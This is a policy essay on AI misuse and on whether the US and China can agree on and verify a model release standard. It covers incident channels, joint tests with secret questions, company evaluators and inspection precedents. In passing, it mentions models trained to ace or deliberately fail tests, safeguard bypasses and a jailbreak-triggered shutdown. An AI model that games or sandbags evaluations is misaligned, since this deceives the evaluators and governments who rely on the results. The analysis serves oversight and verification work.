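Advocates of open models object that delays also keep useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Both have a point, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to use within hours and most hospitals don't.

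After a run of severe software flaws in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He noted that the people responding to attacks were under strain but thought the system seemed to be working. Hacktron observed that researchers with access to closed models had made most of the recent high-profile discoveries, and that it had seen no convincing public evidence of mass attacks through the PHP flaw. This supports Lambert's view for now, but GLM-5.3's weights had been out for only about two months, and criminals may need longer to learn to use them.

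Delaying release works better against cyber misuse than biological misuse, especially if the length of the delay depends on how quickly users install fixes. For biology, a rule requiring developers to filter training data, and to test models against hostile retraining before publishing the weights, would protect people for longer than a delay would.

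## Whether rival states can agree on a standard and check it

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's top models, so a standard that either government rejected would fail to cover many of them. An agreement would require both governments to want to prevent the same danger, and to have a way to check each other's compliance without exposing their own secrets.

### A danger that neither government wants

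The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of both delegations, Kyle Chan argues that terrorists and criminals able to use AI for biological or cyber attacks would threaten both countries. He wants the two governments to agree on common limits to the cyber, chemical and biological help that AI gives, and to share information about people who have tried to misuse models. He also proposes an emergency line, which would help if an armed group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

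Common limits matter because attackers will otherwise use whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI's price comparison illustrates the problem within a single country's industry, since all four companies in it are American-owned. Each government would therefore have to start with its own industry.

In April 2026, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in London on biological misuse.

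In one respect, this agreement is easier to reach than most arms control agreements. A state that secretly keeps missiles it promised to destroy gains an advantage over its rival, but letting its companies offer a chatbot that will help with a pathogen gains it almost nothing militarily and endangers its own people. The temptation to cheat is mostly commercial, because safeguards cost money and sometimes annoy customers.

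Rival states share a stronger interest in preventing biological misuse than cyber misuse, because a contagious disease crosses borders while cyber criminals can choose whom they attack. Some ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, checks a computer's language settings and does not lock files on machines set to Russian. A government that tolerates criminals as long as they attack only foreigners has less reason to restrict the models they use.

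Chinese and Western rules already share some features. GCSP reports that China's TC260 standards have a separate tier for advanced systems, near South Korea's computing threshold. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI requires tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced nothing substantive, according to Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese essayists. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

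The Trump administration returned to the subject at the Beijing summit in May 2026. GCSP reports that Bessent told CNBC the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. When he met Chinese officials in Manhattan in September, he proposed an alert system for serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

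Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together. They are nearly identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage mentions misuse. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text doesn't define what counts as an incident.

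In China's separate account of the September meeting, Xi tells Trump that the two sides can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. This describes what the countries could do but sets no limit on any model.

Bessent came closest to describing a release standard on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange would be useful even without a treaty, since two countries can't compare results until they understand each other's tests. But it would not require anyone to run a test or act on the results.

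### What "minimum guardrails" means

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

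According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said China and the United States should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention misuse or testing models before release.

The clearest result concerned the armed forces. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included even that promise. The promise would also not stop a criminal from using a public model.

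The incident channel was not working in mid-November. Officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters' sources in an earlier report by VOA (2026). The same report mentions planned talks on managing misuse. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention the channel, and neither government has announced that it is in use.

The two governments have agreed in writing to talk and to build a channel, but have published no agreement on misuse. "Minimum guardrails" could eventually mean shared limits on the biological help AI models give, or just a joint statement of principle. Trump said at the same summit that he would not allow strong regulation of AI, which makes a binding release standard unlikely for now.

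### Chips, spies and military secrets

Each government can point to good reasons to distrust the other. In April the White House accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

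Chip controls make a safety agreement harder to reach because they are meant to slow China's progress, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a safety standard had the same aim. American officials worry about helping a competitor catch up. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

Cyber ability also has military value, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can find them in a rival's military networks too. This is one reason the American test under Executive Order 14409 is classified. A standard could exempt military models and cover only those that companies offer the public. But a government may use the same underlying model as the public, and a rival could then learn something about that government's abilities from the model's score with the safeguards off.

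Rival states would also find it hard to share information about attackers. In the spying case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the suspected attacker was a group working for the Chinese state. If American officials told the Chinese government how the company had caught that group, they might help the next group avoid detection. This problem is smaller for biological terrorism, because neither government has much reason to protect the suspect.

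Both countries are also building their own coalitions. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. A Chinese spokesperson criticised "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. In July China established the World AI Cooperation Organization it had proposed. The organization had 29 founding members and soon grew to 37, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

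Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the same collection as Chan, doubts that cooperation against misuse can succeed while the major powers are using advanced technology against each other. He ends by calling for a settlement over Taiwan. That seems too demanding, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and both helped eradicate smallpox during the Cold War.

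Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, proposes a more practical approach that starts with narrow problems, such as filters that block dangerous answers about biology, and builds trust through small projects that expose little. He also wants the rules to leave room for legitimate development, especially in poorer countries.

### What a checker would need to see

A checker would have to answer four questions, and some are much easier than others for someone outside the company.

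| Question | Evidence | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model exceed the threshold? | Test results with the safeguards off | Yes for open weights; otherwise only with the developer's help |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Attacks on the version the public uses | Mostly yes after release, but not before |
| Are the weights secure against theft? | Network design, staff access, practice break-ins | No |
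| Has anything gone wrong? | The developer's logs and incident reports | Only if a victim notices |

Outsiders have already answered the first two questions for some models. UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, and FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four hosted ones.

American officials can download the leading Chinese open-weight models and test them without permission, while Chinese officials can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Under mutual inspection, the United States would therefore reveal more than it learned, at least about the models' abilities. Washington might still accept this if China promised to test models and filter their training data before publishing the weights, because the United States currently has no way to stop a dangerous open release in China.

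### Joint tests that keep the questions secret

Sharing tests can also spread dangerous knowledge. The most informative biology questions and their answers might help someone make a weapon. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do it. A developer that saw the questions could also train its model to do well on them, or to fail on purpose.

Government institutes could avoid much of this by starting with a model that both countries can download. Each would test it with its own secret questions and exchange only the scores and a general description of the method. If the scores were close, each side would have some reason to trust the other's results on models it couldn't download.

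The tests would need many questions. If a model can answer 60 percent of a certain kind of question, and two institutes each ask it a different set of 100, their scores would differ by 14 points or more about one time in twenty by chance. With 1,000 questions each, that figure would fall to about 4 points. If the threshold were 65 percent, two honest institutes using the smaller test could easily disagree about whether the model had crossed it.

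Before the test, each institute could also send the other a digital fingerprint of its questions, which is a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the questions, but it would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. Later the institute could release questions that had become safe to share, and the other side could check that they matched the fingerprint.

Test questions about cyber misuse, like published findings, become safe to share much sooner than those about biological misuse. In biology, the institutes could share tests that use harmless organisms, as the Hong trial did, and keep the rest to themselves. Rival states can therefore build a shared test more easily in cyber, even though they can find a shared interest more easily in biology.

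### Evaluators inside companies

Someone has to be inside the company to check an unreleased closed model or the security of its weights. Dario Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could run their own tests on the model before release, check whether the monitors were switched on, and compare the incident log with what the company had told the government. They could watch a hired team try to steal a dummy file.

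Companies currently decide how much evaluators see. Anthropic and OpenAI both promote independent evaluation, but they can limit evaluators' access and stop using them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. An evaluator who depends on the company for access and future work has a reason to be lenient. A standard could reduce that pressure by having a government choose the evaluators and by protecting their access until the review ends. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would also require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and keep dangerous findings confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

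Neither country is likely to let the other's officials work inside its leading AI companies, where they could learn far more than whether the safeguards hold. Each government could instead use its own evaluators and exchange signed summaries. That would be much easier to accept, but each side would have to trust the other's summaries.

Evaluators from a third country might be a compromise. Singapore, for example, has signed the American supply chain declaration and still cooperates with Beijing on AI. A neutral team would need to work on the company's own machines, because a copy of the weights in Singapore would be one more target for thieves. Both governments would also have to trust the team not to pass on what it saw.

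Incident reports are an easier way to check compliance because more than one party often has evidence. If a model hosted in the United States attacked a Chinese hospital, the developer would have a record of the requests and the hospital a record of the intrusion. If the developer's government reported nothing, the Chinese government would know that someone had missed or hidden the attack. GCSP suggests a common 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, including stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks that do harm and failures of biological safeguards. By comparison, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach.

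### The state of the testing bodies

CAISSI is the natural American partner for joint testing, but it has no permanent leader, the Associated Press reports. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

It has also stopped publishing its research. The administration reportedly told it to stop releasing assessments of leading models, according to Hsiao's June article, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Some work still reaches the public through partners, such as the DualChem chemistry test, which Scale AI published.

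Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the agency's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both may be right, but a foreign government would have trouble relying on an agency whose independence is in doubt and whose results it can't read.

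There is good reason to keep a report secret if it would help attackers, but less reason to withhold a test's overall score, number of attempts or date. CAISI could publish those and keep the dangerous details classified, which would also give China and other countries results to compare with their own.

Britain's institute has more money and still publishes, but it had to pause its riskiest cyber tests in August. China has several groups that do this kind of work, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but no single institute with the same role. Before any joint test, the Chinese government would have to decide who could speak for it about the results.

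### The 18-day shutdown as a test case

In June the United States enforced security rules on its own. The Commerce Department issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report of a way around the safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so both models stayed off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

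The order shows that a government can stop the use of a hosted model, though not an open-weight one, within hours. An international agreement wouldn't need its own enforcement body if members reliably acted that fast against their own companies.

But nationality was a poor basis for a rule against misuse. Under the order, a hospital worker in Canada lost access while an American criminal kept it. On its face, the order also shut out British government testers, who could have helped check whether the repaired safeguards worked. A misuse standard would do better to restrict the dangerous abilities for all unvetted users, whatever their nationality.

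Other governments also had no good way to judge the order. They couldn't examine the evidence, and Anthropic disputed that the evidence justified the order. From abroad, a real safety measure would have looked much the same as an attempt to keep the best models for Americans.

An agreement could require any government that suspends a model to tell its partners which safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and what repair would end the suspension. The partners could then test the repair themselves. This would have been possible in June without publishing the jailbreak, and it might have shortened the shutdown for users in other countries.

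### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspections

Supporters of verification often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards and pointed to the agency as a model for verification. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts it to a weapon. They plan their work around the amount needed for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium.

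Model weights are harder to track than plutonium because a thief can copy them onto a few hard drives and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Advanced chips are more like plutonium, since they are scarce and countable. But a count of chips shows only who could train a powerful model, not whether its safeguards work, and China is unlikely to disclose its count while the United States is trying to limit its supply.

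The nuclear treaty also allows five states, including the United States and China, to have nuclear weapons without requiring them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI agreement would have to start with those two leading powers, which have the least experience of being inspected under that system.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more encouraging precedent. The United States, China and Russia all belong. Companies declare their work with listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit their plants. A site can cover or restrict access to sensitive equipment as long as it gives inspectors another way to answer their questions. Evaluators at an AI company could similarly run tests without seeing the code or the weights.

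An AI model's abilities are harder to establish than the contents of a chemical sample. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals also change slowly. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Britain, whereas an AI threshold might need revision within months. Inspectors can also miss weapons that a state deliberately hides. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks.

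The Australia Group's 42 member countries and the European Union agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export licence. Each member applies the lists under its own law, and the group has no treaty or inspectors. Members of a similar group for AI could agree on a list of dangerous abilities and the tests for them. The group could start quickly and would fit the US government's preference for cooperation between sovereign states.

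Export controls like the Australia Group's fail for open weights, which people in any country can download once a developer publishes them. China and Russia are also outside the group. A similar group for AI without China would leave out the developers of the leading open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by only months.

A less familiar precedent fits misuse better. In 2004 the UN Security Council, with American and Chinese support, required every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Countries report on their own laws, and the council doesn't send inspectors. A similar resolution could require every state with a frontier developer to have a release standard. It would do little to check compliance, but it would give the American and Chinese governments a common duty without asking either to open its laboratories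 to inspectors.

Past efforts to control biological weapons give reason to doubt that rival states will agree on an AI standard and be able to check it. Negotiators spent years drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. O'Hanlon points out that work in laboratories and on computers doesn't need the large, distinctive buildings that make other weapons programmes easier to find.

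### Signs of progress that outsiders could see

The incident channel is the easiest part of the US–China agreement to test. Each government could send the other a practice alert about an invented incident, and both could publish how long the alert took to reach someone who understood it. They could also publish their definition of an incident, which should include early signs of biological misuse as well as attacks that have already happened.

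A joint score for one open-weight model would be better evidence still, because officials on both sides would have to do technical work together. If their results differed, they would learn why before they had to rely on such a score in an urgent case. Zheng expects agreement between the two countries to be necessary but not sufficient, so they could then invite other testing institutes to repeat the exercise.

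The leaders could define their guardrails in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. UN members will discuss responsible AI on 15 December and hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed Singapore's proposal for a convention, though the proposal still leaves open whether one country would have to accept another's evaluation. If the incident channel hasn't carried even a practice message by May, sceptics will have good reason to doubt that the US and China are ready for anything harder.
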